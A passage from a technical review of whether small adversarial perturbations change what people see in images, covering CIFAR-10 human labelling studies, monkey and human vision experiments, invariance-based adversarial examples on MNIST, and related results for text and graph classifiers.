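The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it mislabels 632 of the 2,629 pictures without any attack. In its standard form, AutoAttack returns such pictures unchanged. If the team used it that way, nearly a quarter of the "attacked" pictures were identical to their clean versions. The whole fall in human accuracy would then come from the other 1,997 pictures, where accuracy would have fallen by about 30 points.

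### How firm the 90% is

The figure comes from three members of the group running the study. They knew the pictures had been attacked and may have expected to be fooled. They had no training beyond the instructions, though they already knew CIFAR-10. The set had no comparison pictures, such as ones with random noise of the same size or ones on which the attack had failed. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the damage is specific to the attack and how much would come from any change of up to 8 steps per pixel value in such a small picture.

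The team's calculation also keeps the figure within a narrow range. Every rater gets at least 73.7% from the 7,371 assumed successes, and someone who guessed at random on the difficult pictures would score about 76% overall. Accuracy between 55% and 70% on those pictures gives a total between 88% and 92%. A total close to 90% is therefore less surprising than if people had labelled the whole test set.

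People also mislabel some clean CIFAR-10 pictures. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, Andrej Karpathy reported labelling 400 of them with about 94% accuracy. At that rate, a person would mislabel about 600 of the 10,000 unaltered test pictures. The 2,629 pictures account for 300 to 400 of those errors, which leaves 200 to 300 among the pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues assumed people would get right. Counting these errors would lower the human figure to about 87% or 88%. This correction is rough because a sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

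Better data already exist for this check. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 labels from 2,571 people for the clean CIFAR-10 test set, about 51 for each picture. Anyone with the list of 2,629 pictures could use these labels to measure how often people mislabel the clean versions of the other 7,371. The labels could also replace those the three raters gave the clean pictures, because they come from people who had not just seen an attacked version.

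Having so many labels per picture also makes it possible to measure which answer people agree on, which is the answer the human-agreement limit treats as correct. Averaging three people's individual scores underestimates this limit because it counts every mistake each person makes, even though one person's mistake does not change what a picture shows.

A larger problem makes the estimate too high. The human-agreement limit depends on the perturbations that most affect people, but AutoAttack searched for ones that affect the network. An attack aimed at people might change the apparent class of many more pictures, including some of the 7,371. Even when a perturbed picture does not fool the network, it may look like a different class to a person. The certified digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested gave the same label to digits that people read differently after perturbation. Bartoldson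 and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their numbers do not measure how people would do against an attack aimed at them. They present the human averages as upper bounds, which is correct for a human limit under attack as long as individual slips are a small part of the error.

### Pictures that defeat other models

The set of invalid pictures is specific to one network, because AutoAttack computes its changes from the network under test. A different network could fail on different pictures, or on the same pictures after different changes. Removing the 727 pictures from the test for every model would therefore discard some models' errors on pictures whose original class is still clear after the attack.

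*Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) reports a very different result from a human study. Its attack, ScoreAG, uses a diffusion model to alter a picture while trying to preserve its content. Sixty people labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and could choose "Other / I don't know". Their majority vote was right on all 50 clean pictures and on 94% of the attacked versions, although the network was right on only 2% of the attacked versions. The average change had an ℓ2 size of 0.68, 36% above the usual budget.

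People did much better on ScoreAG's pictures than on AutoAttack's, but the two studies differ in several ways. ScoreAG had no ℓ∞ limit, and its target was apparently a network without adversarial training, which an attacker can fool without making a picture look like something else. The ScoreAG study also took a majority vote of 60 people and chose its 50 pictures at random from each class, while Bartoldson and colleagues averaged individual scores on pictures that had all fooled a strong network.

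*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives some informal evidence of invalid pictures from another robust design at the 8/255 budget. The network under attack combines predictions from several of its internal layers and from copies of the picture at different resolutions. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, successful attacks within the budget often seemed to change what people saw as well as what the network predicted. Fort showed two attacked pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of classes. Most of the audience took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the network had.

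Two selected examples cannot show how often this happens, and the short list probably made agreement more likely. Fort also helped design the defence, so he had an interest in making its failures look reasonable. Even so, the demonstration makes it less likely that invalid pictures at this budget are specific to one WideResNet.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the original study on the same pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues put 25 of them online as the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, which asks visitors to label the attacked version of each picture and then the clean one. The site collects scores, but the team has not published an analysis of them. Visitors also read beforehand that the perturbations trick people. Unless the team drew the 25 pictures at random, even thousands of answers would not give an estimate for the full 2,629.

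No one seems to have published labels for these pictures from newer vision models, although GPT-4 is now several generations old. Replacing it would change the count of invalid pictures even if the people's labels stayed the same, because GPT-4's label decides whether a picture is valid when only one person gives the original label, and with low confidence. A more accurate model would probably make some of the 727 invalid pictures count as valid. That wouldn't show whether people can see the original class in them, and researchers would need to check the model's labels against those of a large group of people before using them in place of human labels.

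### Common cause or coincidence

If human performance and the predicted plateau match because of a common cause, a network at the plateau would fail on roughly the images whose class people can no longer see and classify nearly all the others correctly.

The deceptive pictures are the best evidence for this, since the network and most of the people made the same mistake on them. The team found that at least two of three people matched the network on 39% of the invalid pictures, compared with the roughly 3% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other classes. That baseline is too low, because both people and networks confuse cats with dogs more readily than with trucks, which produces some agreement even when the attack has no common effect on them. A fairer baseline, which the team does not report, would compare people's answers on one attacked picture of a cat with the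 network's answers on other attacked pictures of cats.

Other studies have found only partial agreement between robust networks and people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two adversarially trained ImageNet networks classified differently. One network might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judgements per picture. Each of the four networks tested matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

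The 50% result is weaker evidence than it looks. When two networks label a picture differently and a person must choose between those two labels, exactly one network matches the person, so the networks' average agreement with people has to be about 50%. Results from 17 other robust networks, which Reznik and colleagues did not use to make the pictures, are more informative. Their labels matched people's 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These networks were clearly responding to some of what people see, but adversarial training had not given them human category boundaries.

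Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models on 105 benchmarks and found only a weak overall correlation between AutoAttack robustness and average alignment with human vision. Neither study used CIFAR-10 images with 8/255 perturbations, so they do not rule out a close match there. But their results make it unsafe to assume that a more robust network will make the same mistakes as people.

Training could push a network away from human judgements. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks like either a dog or a horse after the ten-step attack used in training. Adversarial training still rewards the network for answering "horse". If this happens often, it could eventually lift the network's score above the human-agreement limit. They present this as a preliminary observation and do not report how many training pictures are affected.

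Comparing human accuracy with the predicted plateau at several perturbation budgets would be a stronger test than a single match at 8/255. Both should be higher at 4/255, whatever causes the ceiling, because smaller perturbations make the task easier for people and for the network. The test is whether they stay close to each other. If human accuracy rose to 95% but the plateau rose only to 92%, the match at 8/255 would look like a coincidence.

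For a more direct test, researchers could attack the leaderboard's older and weaker networks in the same way, mix the resulting pictures, and have a large group of people label them without knowing which network each picture had fooled. If invalid pictures cause the plateau, their share of the remaining failures should rise as networks improve, from 28% for the 73.71% network towards 100%. If the share did not rise, a network at 90% would probably still fail on many pictures that people can recognize.

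## Laboratory experiments on human and primate vision

The CIFAR-10 labels came from three members of one research group, who looked at pictures 32 pixels wide. If small perturbations change what people see, recruited viewers should make similar mistakes with larger photographs. Vision researchers have tested this by computing perturbations on neural networks and showing the altered pictures to people or monkeys. The effect on people was small in early experiments but became large when researchers attacked adversarially trained networks.

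### Attacks computed on ordinary networks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people on ImageNet photographs. Each photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, and a rapid series of random patterns then limited how long the brain could process it. The viewer then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The team computed each perturbation on ten networks at once and let every pixel value change by up to 32 steps on the 0–255 scale, four times the CIFAR-10 budget.

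A perturbation could cause mistakes just by making a picture harder to see. To control for this, the team also added each perturbation upside down, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its match with the picture. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which includes this experiment, reports that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control. In another condition, the right answer was not among the choices, so a viewer might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog. More often than chance would predict, people chose the class that the perturbation favoured.

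Elsayed and colleagues judged that these perturbations generally do not fool people who have unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people as long as they liked to tell cats from dogs. Their error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control, though the perturbation may have raised the rate just by covering details that distinguish the two animals.

Their main experiments used smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, without a time limit, and picked the one that looked more like a named class. For example, one of two versions of an omelette photograph was altered towards "cat", and people were asked which looked more like a cat. Someone unaffected by the perturbation would pick the cat version half the time. On average, people made the choice predicted by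 the networks 53% to 57% of the time. In the omelette type of experiment, they made it 52% of the time when the change was only 2 steps. A network not used to compute the perturbations made the predicted choice 85% of the time.

These effects are reliable, but they are not label changes, because a slight preference counts as an effect even when both pictures plainly show an omelette. When viewers had to classify a single picture, they made few errors even at 16 steps. Attacks on ordinary networks therefore seem to leave the class of a large photograph clear at the benchmark's budget of 8.

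The design of the attacked network also affects how people see the perturbation. In a further experiment, 396 people compared two perturbations aimed at the same class, one computed on a transformer and the other on a convolutional network, the family that includes WideResNet. They more often found the transformer's version closer to the target class, and its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. A transformer now holds the highest published CIFAR-10 score. If robust networks differ in the same way, attacks on this transformer might mislead people more often than attacks on the best WideResNet did, but nobody seems to have tested this.

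The choice of answers offered in an experiment can make people and networks look more alike than they are. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), people could often anticipate how a network would label pictures designed to fool it, including some that looked like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that this agreement was weak, varied widely between people and pictures, and fell almost to chance once they controlled for the selection of pictures and answers. This result is a reason to be cautious about short lists of answers like the one in Fort's lecture demonstration, although static is very different from a slightly altered photograph.

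### Recordings from monkey neurons

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) used implanted electrodes to record activity at 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. The monkey looked at clean and altered photographs during the recordings. The team used an adversarially trained network to predict each site's response, then attacked the network to produce new pictures. They showed these to the monkey and refitted the network to the new recordings, repeating the process over six days. Between the second day and the last, the effect of the smallest perturbations on the neurons grew by a factor of 2.7.

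The perturbations had ℓ2 sizes from 1 to 10. A change of 1 is smaller than turning a single pixel from black to white. When 50 people judged whether two pictures differed by this much, they were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, but the neurons still responded to the change. On average, the IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two adversarially trained networks. The IT sites' true sensitivity is probably higher, because the team could attack the networks directly but had only an approximate model of the neurons.

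A typical site normally responded weakly to pictures from some classes. When such a picture was changed by about 4, the site responded to it as strongly as to pictures from its preferred class. With a change of 10, the response was stronger (310 spikes per second, against 216 for the preferred class). The altered pictures usually did not look like the preferred class, so a large change in the responses of single neurons does not imply a change in the label a person would give. Guo and colleagues suggested that later processing might correct the errors, or that recognition might be less robust than it seems.

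*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) showed in three monkeys that a network can also guide such changes precisely. The team chose a target pattern of activity across about ten IT sites and computed a subtle perturbation of each photograph to produce it. Activity typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction, about two and a half times as far as it moved in unintended ones. The network predicted larger and more precise effects than the team measured. The monkeys only looked at the pictures, so this experiment too does not show whether the apparent class changed.

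### Attacks computed on robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 viewers online and showed them photographs of 224 × 224 pixels for 200 milliseconds each. Viewers then chose among nine kinds of animal, with no time limit. The team computed the perturbations on four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

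Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at an ℓ2 size of 30. At the same size, perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 3 led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. A photograph of a dog could be pushed towards any of the eight other animals. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal had no such effect at this size. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

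The contrast probably arises because ordinary networks respond to faint patterns that mean nothing to people, which an attacker can exploit. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore many of these patterns. An attacker must then alter the features the network still uses, some of which people also use.

A different kind of experiment supports this explanation. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) altered pictures heavily while keeping a network's response nearly constant. People classified the altered pictures more accurately when the network was robust, so changes that barely affect a robust network's response also tend to leave the class visible to people. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, who optimised pictures, some of them for CIFAR-10 classifiers, until two networks disagreed about them. When one network was robust and the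 other ordinary, people tended to agree with the robust one. When both were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the picture.

### Converting the budgets

An ℓ2 size of 30 is well beyond the benchmark's budget, even allowing for the larger picture. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 pixel values. Changing each value by 8 steps gives an ℓ2 size of √150,528 × 8/255, or 12.2. A size of 30 is enough to change every value by nearly 20 steps, or to turn 300 pixels from black to white. The table puts the experiments on a common scale, assuming 224 × 224 pictures for Elsayed and Guo, as Guo and colleagues do when converting between the norms.

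| Source of the budget | Stated budget | Corresponding ℓ2 size | Steps per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 benchmark | ℓ∞ 8/255 | up to 1.74 | up to 8 |
| Elsayed and colleagues, main condition | ℓ∞ 32/255 | up to 48.7 | up to 32 |
| Guo and colleagues | ℓ2 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 0.7 to 6.6 if spread evenly |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, paired pictures | ℓ∞ 2/255 to 16/255 | up to 3.5 to 27.8 | up to 2 to 16 |
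| Gaziv and colleagues, 2023, main result | ℓ2 30 | 30 | 20 if spread evenly |

Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of only 19, so with a change of 30, some of the 2023 pictures may really show a new animal rather than an illusion of one. This makes no difference for the benchmark, because the original label no longer applies in either case.

The 2023 experiment also gives some evidence at smaller sizes. With perturbations from the network trained at 3, the share of people choosing the intended class passed 10% at an ℓ2 size of about 9, below 12.2. But an ℓ2 attacker can change some values by far more than 8 steps, so these perturbations may still exceed the ℓ∞ limit. Gaziv and colleagues also tried ℓ∞ attacks and judged by eye that the effects were comparable. They found that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks produced much weaker targeted effects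 than those trained against ℓ2 attacks. The leading CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 are trained against ℓ∞ attacks. None of these experiments measured how often people misname large photographs after an ℓ∞ 8/255 attack on a robust network.

Even if norms could be converted perfectly, the pictures would differ in detail. A CIFAR-10 picture has about 1,000 pixels and a 224 × 224 photograph about 50,000, so a viewer of the smaller picture has far less to rely on when an attack damages part of it. People may therefore be more vulnerable to an 8-step change on CIFAR-10. Pictures that already resemble another class are probably the easiest to make look like that class. Elsayed and colleagues give an informal example, a somewhat dog-like cat that looks more like a dog after a change of 8 steps. Small size and resemblance between classes could both have contributed to the 727 invalid CIFAR-10 images.

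### How better networks could change the benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues connect these findings to how the benchmark works. Because AutoAttack targets the network under test, a weak network fails on patterns that people barely notice, and the original label remains correct. A stronger network resists those patterns, so the attacks that still defeat it are more likely to alter features that people use. If this continues as networks improve, attacks that change the correct label will account for a growing share of the remaining errors, and the score will increasingly understate how close a network is to human performance.

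The contrast between ordinary and robust networks supports this argument well. There is less evidence that the effect keeps growing from one robust network to the next. In the 2023 experiment, raising the training budget from 1 to 3 made the attacks more disruptive to people, but raising it to 10 made them less disruptive at a given size. A larger training budget is also not the same as a higher benchmark score, so these three networks cannot show what will happen at the top of the leaderboard.

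People were also more robust than the networks. A perturbation typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as it disrupted another network of the same robust type. At a budget just large enough to fool such a network, many people would still see the original animal. This fits the CIFAR-10 labels, where most of the pictures that fooled the best network still showed their original class. It also suggests that networks can become considerably more robust before they reach the human-agreement limit.

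### Robustness and similarity to human vision

If robust networks generally see more as people do, robustness and similarity to human vision should rise together across many models. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, found only a weak link across their 144 models. Their 105 measures came from Brain-Score, a library that compares networks with brain recordings and human behaviour and also tests their performance on difficult pictures. They calculated how much of the variation in AutoAttack accuracy the average score in each category could explain:

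| Average score | ℓ∞ 0.25/255 | ℓ∞ 0.5/255 | ℓ∞ 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Performance on image tasks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

At 1/255, none of the three relationships was statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence against the 2023 result than it appears. The largest budget was an eighth of the CIFAR-10 budget, and only some of the models were adversarially trained. None of the measures covered how an attack on the model affects a human viewer. The averages also hid large differences between individual measures. Models whose responses to texture were more like the brain's, or that relied more on shape than on texture, tended to be more robust.

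Reznik and colleagues provide a closer test because all their networks were robust. Across the 17 networks not used to make the pictures, agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and was not significantly related to robust accuracy. However, the generated pictures did not stay within a small distance of any photograph, and adversarial training does not directly teach a network how to respond to pictures so far from its training pictures.

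A correlation across existing models also cannot show what would happen if researchers made a network more human-like. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), researchers trained networks to classify pictures while matching activity in the human visual system. Matching later stages of the visual pathway made the networks more resistant to ℓ∞ attacks. However, the test used PGD, which can make some designs look more robust than they are. Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven brain-inspired models from their comparison because AutoAttack could not run on designs that altered or hid the gradients. They suggest that earlier reports may have overestimated those models' robustness.

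## Small perturbations built to change the true label

In the experiments described so far, researchers computed perturbations to mislead a network and then checked whether the same perturbations also misled people. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for small changes that give a picture a new correct label, without using the classifiers they planned to test, and then checked whether robust classifiers' predictions changed.

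### Two opposite mistakes

A sensitivity-based adversarial example is the familiar kind, in which a small change leaves the true class alone but changes the classifier's answer. In an invariance-based adversarial example, a small change gives the picture a new true class but the classifier's answer stays the same:

sensitivity-based: f(x*) ≠ f(x), O(x*) = O(x), ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

invariance-based: f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

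Here f is the classifier, O is the oracle, x is a picture that the classifier labels correctly, and x* is the altered version. In the invariance-based case, people must also see a definite class in x*, so a picture altered beyond recognition does not count.

A standard attack succeeds only when the classifier's answer changes, so it cannot find invariance-based examples. The network had failed on all 727 invalid CIFAR-10 pictures, so none was invariance-based. Those pictures lower the network's score, whereas invariance-based examples raise it.

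Whether such examples exist depends on the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation:

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which O(x + Δ) is a class other than y

A budget rules out changes to the true label only if it is smaller than ε*(x) for every picture. In the earlier one-number example, ε* is 0.2 for the A point, which is less than the budget of 0.3. Finding ε* exactly would require asking people about every possible perturbation. In practice, researchers look for any small perturbation that changes the true label, and its size is an upper bound on ε*.

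### Turning an 8 into a 3

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They chose it because it was the only vision dataset on which networks already resisted large perturbations. Its digits are also simple enough that comparing them pixel by pixel is meaningful.

One version of their algorithm tries to change as few pixels as possible, a count known as the ℓ0 norm. For a test picture of an 8, it works as follows:

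1. Take the training pictures of all other digits, leaving out the least typical 20%. Make copies that are slightly rotated, shifted, slanted or resized, since these changes rarely alter which digit a person sees.
2. Find the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the published example, this is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two pictures differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
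4. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates, including the unaltered 8.
5. Score each candidate with an image generator trained on digits, which estimates how plausible it is as a 3, and use the scores to discard changes that the new digit does not need.

The last steps roughly halve the number of changed pixels. In the example, only one of the three clusters matters, and the other two make the 3 look more like the particular training picture it came from. Successful examples changed an average of 25.9 out of 784 pixels.

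The simpler ℓ∞ version finds a nearby picture of a chosen digit and moves every pixel towards it by up to ε. With ε = 0.3, a white stroke that belongs only to the old digit fades to 0.7, and a stroke that belongs only to the new one brightens from 0 to 0.3. With ε = 0.4, they reach 0.6 and 0.4, so the old digit is barely brighter than the new one. One member of the team also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the perturbation limit.

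Forty evaluators each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They were unanimous on 98 of the study's 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on the same new digit.

| Budget | Automated attack | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 25 pixels | 55% | no rate given |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
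| ℓ∞ 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The automated rates at ℓ0 and ℓ∞ 0.3 may be slightly too high. An earlier version of the work, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives the same two percentages in a table, but its text reports 48 successes out of 100 for ℓ0 and 14 out of 100 for ℓ∞. The ℓ0 count of 48 matches the other outcomes: people kept the original label on 34 digits and reached no consensus on 18, which brings the total to 100. The higher figures may include digits whose most common label changed without reaching 70% agreement.

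The gap between 37% and 88% at the same budget shows how much the automated search misses. A failed search therefore does not prove that no perturbation within the budget can change a digit's true label.

### A correct certificate for the wrong label

The digit classifier mentioned earlier has a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automated examples at that budget. It agreed with people on 63% of those examples (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the digits altered by hand.

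A program that always repeated the original label would get almost the same results. People saw a new digit in 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so the program would agree with them on about 63% and 12%, respectively. The certificate is mathematically correct, but on most of the handmade digits it guarantees an answer that people consider wrong.

The digits altered by hand came from a random sample, so they also give a rough upper bound on the human-agreement limit. With perturbations of up to 0.4, about 88% of test digits can be changed so that people see another digit. A classifier that always agreed with people could then score no more than about 12% on the standard measure (with 50 digits, the margin of error is about 9 points). The certified classifier scores at least 87%. As in the one-number example, scoring by original label ranks a classifier that is mostly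 wrong under attack far above one that always agrees with people.

Other robust models failed in the same way. The table compares their standard scores with their agreement with people on the successful automated examples:

| Model | Robust accuracy, original label, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, original label, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
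| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

These agreement figures come from only 21 examples at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, but the ordinary network clearly did best. Even so, it missed about half of the new digits at 0.4. All three models did worse at 0.3 because a smaller change is less likely to alter a model's answer.

Binary-ABS can miss these changes because it turns every pixel fully black or fully white before classifying the picture, with the cut-off in the middle of the range. A black pixel that an attacker raises to 0.4 goes back to 0, and a white one lowered to 0.6 goes back to 1. This removes the attack before classification, but it also removes the new digit that people can see. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after this step.

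Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits. Even a network trained at 0.1 agreed less often than the ordinary network. Robustness mostly stopped at the training budget, but the loss of agreement extended beyond it. A network trained at 0.2 scored 6% against attacks of 0.3, and it was also worse than the ordinary network at recognising digits that had changed class at 0.3 or more.

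### Why one budget cannot prevent both mistakes

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between norms and human judgement. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Moving the whole 3 sideways by one pixel can change more than 20 pixels, yet it remains a 3. A classifier can score perfectly with a budget below 20 pixels and still fail on the shifted 3, but with a budget of 20 or more it can score perfectly only by calling the 5 a 3. A distance measure that always matched human judgement would avoid this, but they prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task.

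This argument applies to any budget above ε*(x) for some picture. It doesn't show that a classifier robust below ε* must also miss real changes. The evidence for that comes from the experiment with small training budgets, and its result could reflect how those networks learned.

Some classifiers make both mistakes. Jacobsen and colleagues built one that separates points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is almost perfectly accurate on ordinary test points. An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the coordinates the classifier uses and enlarge the ones it ignores, so that it outputs "inner" although the point is still on the outer sphere. An attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and enlarge only the ignored coordinates until the point is on the outer sphere, and the output remains "inner". A test for sensitivity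 detects only the failures that start on the outer sphere.

### Overly robust features

A classifier can ignore the difference between an 8 and a 3 and still do well on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how people collect datasets. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so even an unlimited number of them might never include the altered digits. A feature can therefore predict the label well throughout the dataset, and withstand large perturbations, without being what makes a digit an 8. In their example, the number of bright pixels identifies 8s in MNIST fairly well and withstands changes of 0.4, but it is probably of little use for identifying handwritten 8s in general.

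They make the idea precise with an artificial task. Each input has a true class z, which is +1 or −1. Its first feature is z/2, and the sign of this feature defines the true class. Its second feature is either +1 or −1. In the world at large, it matches z only slightly more than half the time, but in the cleaned-up dataset it matches with probability

(1 + 1/(1 + α)) / 2

where α is a small number. For α = 0.1, this is about 95%. (The task also has many weak features, which make an ordinary classifier easy to attack.)

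A classifier that looks only at the second feature therefore gets about 95% on the dataset. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 cannot push the second feature from +1 or −1 past zero, so the classifier's robust accuracy is the same. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature reverses the true class, so the same attacker can make every answer wrong while the benchmark score stays at about 95%.

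If researchers know that a feature should not affect the label, they can vary it at random during training. Tramèr and colleagues did this on MNIST by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. High scores at large perturbation budgets became harder to reach, and the networks agreed with people more often. Networks trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

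*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) tests training directly on altered digits. The paper first reproduces the trade-off on 100 of Tramèr and colleagues' handmade examples. Adversarial training raised a network's accuracy against PGD from 0% to 88.9% but cut its agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example at once gave 79% accuracy against PGD and 71% agreement with people. That run was unstable, and at one point the figures reached 87% and 76%, which suggests that better training could remove much of the trade-off. However, the team chose that point after the run, and each figure comes from about 100 pictures.

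They also found that the algorithm often mislabeled its own examples, so they used the most common answer from ten people as labels instead. The mislabeling fits the original success rates, since the automated attack failed on many digits.

### Similar results in text and graphs

Text offers an easier way to build both kinds of example, because replacing a word with a synonym usually keeps the meaning and replacing it with an antonym usually changes it. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. These are the success rates of the two attacks on a model called BERT:

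| Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| Certified (random synonym swaps) | 11% | 63% |
| Standard adversarial | 22% | 57% |
| Balanced (synonyms and antonyms) | 26% | 34% |

Certified training made the model ignore more antonyms as well as more synonyms. Standard adversarial training reduced the synonym attack's success without making the model ignore more antonyms, so the trade-off depends partly on the training method. Balanced training, which trains a model to represent synonym versions as similar to the original and antonym versions as different, did better than ordinary training against both attacks. The antonym rates are approximate because some swaps leave the correct answer unchanged, and Chen and colleagues did not have people check the swaps.

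A node classifier labels each node in a graph, such as a paper in a citation network, using the node's features and links. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated artificial graphs from a known formula, so they could calculate exactly which class was most likely for a node before and after an attack. No image dataset allows this. In one setting, linking each test node to three more nodes of the other class changed the most likely class for 47% of the test nodes.

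Over-robustness is robustness beyond the point where the correct class changes. In one setting, it made up 30.3% of the measured robustness of a common graph network. That share fell to 20.9% when the network was combined with label propagation, which spreads known labels along the graph's links, and to 11.4% when the original network faced a stronger attack. Over-robustness inflated scores under strong attacks without changing the ranking of the models, but under weak attacks it could change the ranking considerably.

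Gosch and colleagues also proved that accuracy and robustness no longer conflict on this task if the oracle's labels determine what counts as a mistake. The most accurate possible classifier then makes neither sensitivity-based nor invariance-based errors. The proof extends Suggala and colleagues' approach to linked data and assumes that the oracle is itself the most accurate possible classifier.

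### How far this applies to CIFAR-10

The MNIST budgets are very large by CIFAR-10 standards. A change of 0.4 is 102 steps on the 0–255 scale, compared with the benchmark's 8. But MNIST digits also lie further apart because they are mostly pure black and white, so comparing raw sizes is misleading. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes. It is 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10, so each budget can be expressed as a share of that distance.

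Two papers offer some evidence about how larger perturbations affect human labels on CIFAR-10. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, could reliably fool human labellers with changes of 25/255. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, judged from example images that attacks on robust networks partly change what an image shows at 16/255 and often change its class at 32/255.

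| Dataset and budget | Share of the smallest distance between classes | Effect on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 15% | 7.3% of test pictures invalid, by Bartoldson and colleagues' count |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 30% | some pictures partly changed |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 41% | 21% to 26% changed |
| CIFAR-10, 25/255 | 46% | labellers reliably fooled |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 54% | 37% to 88% changed |
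| CIFAR-10, 32/255 | 59% | class often changed |

Relative to the distance between classes, the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 corresponds to about 0.11 on MNIST, a budget at which none of these studies tested human labels. The dramatic MNIST results are therefore more relevant to CIFAR-10 defences designed for 32/255 than to the standard benchmark. The comparison is rough because ε* depends on what people see and can be much smaller than the distance to the nearest image of another class.

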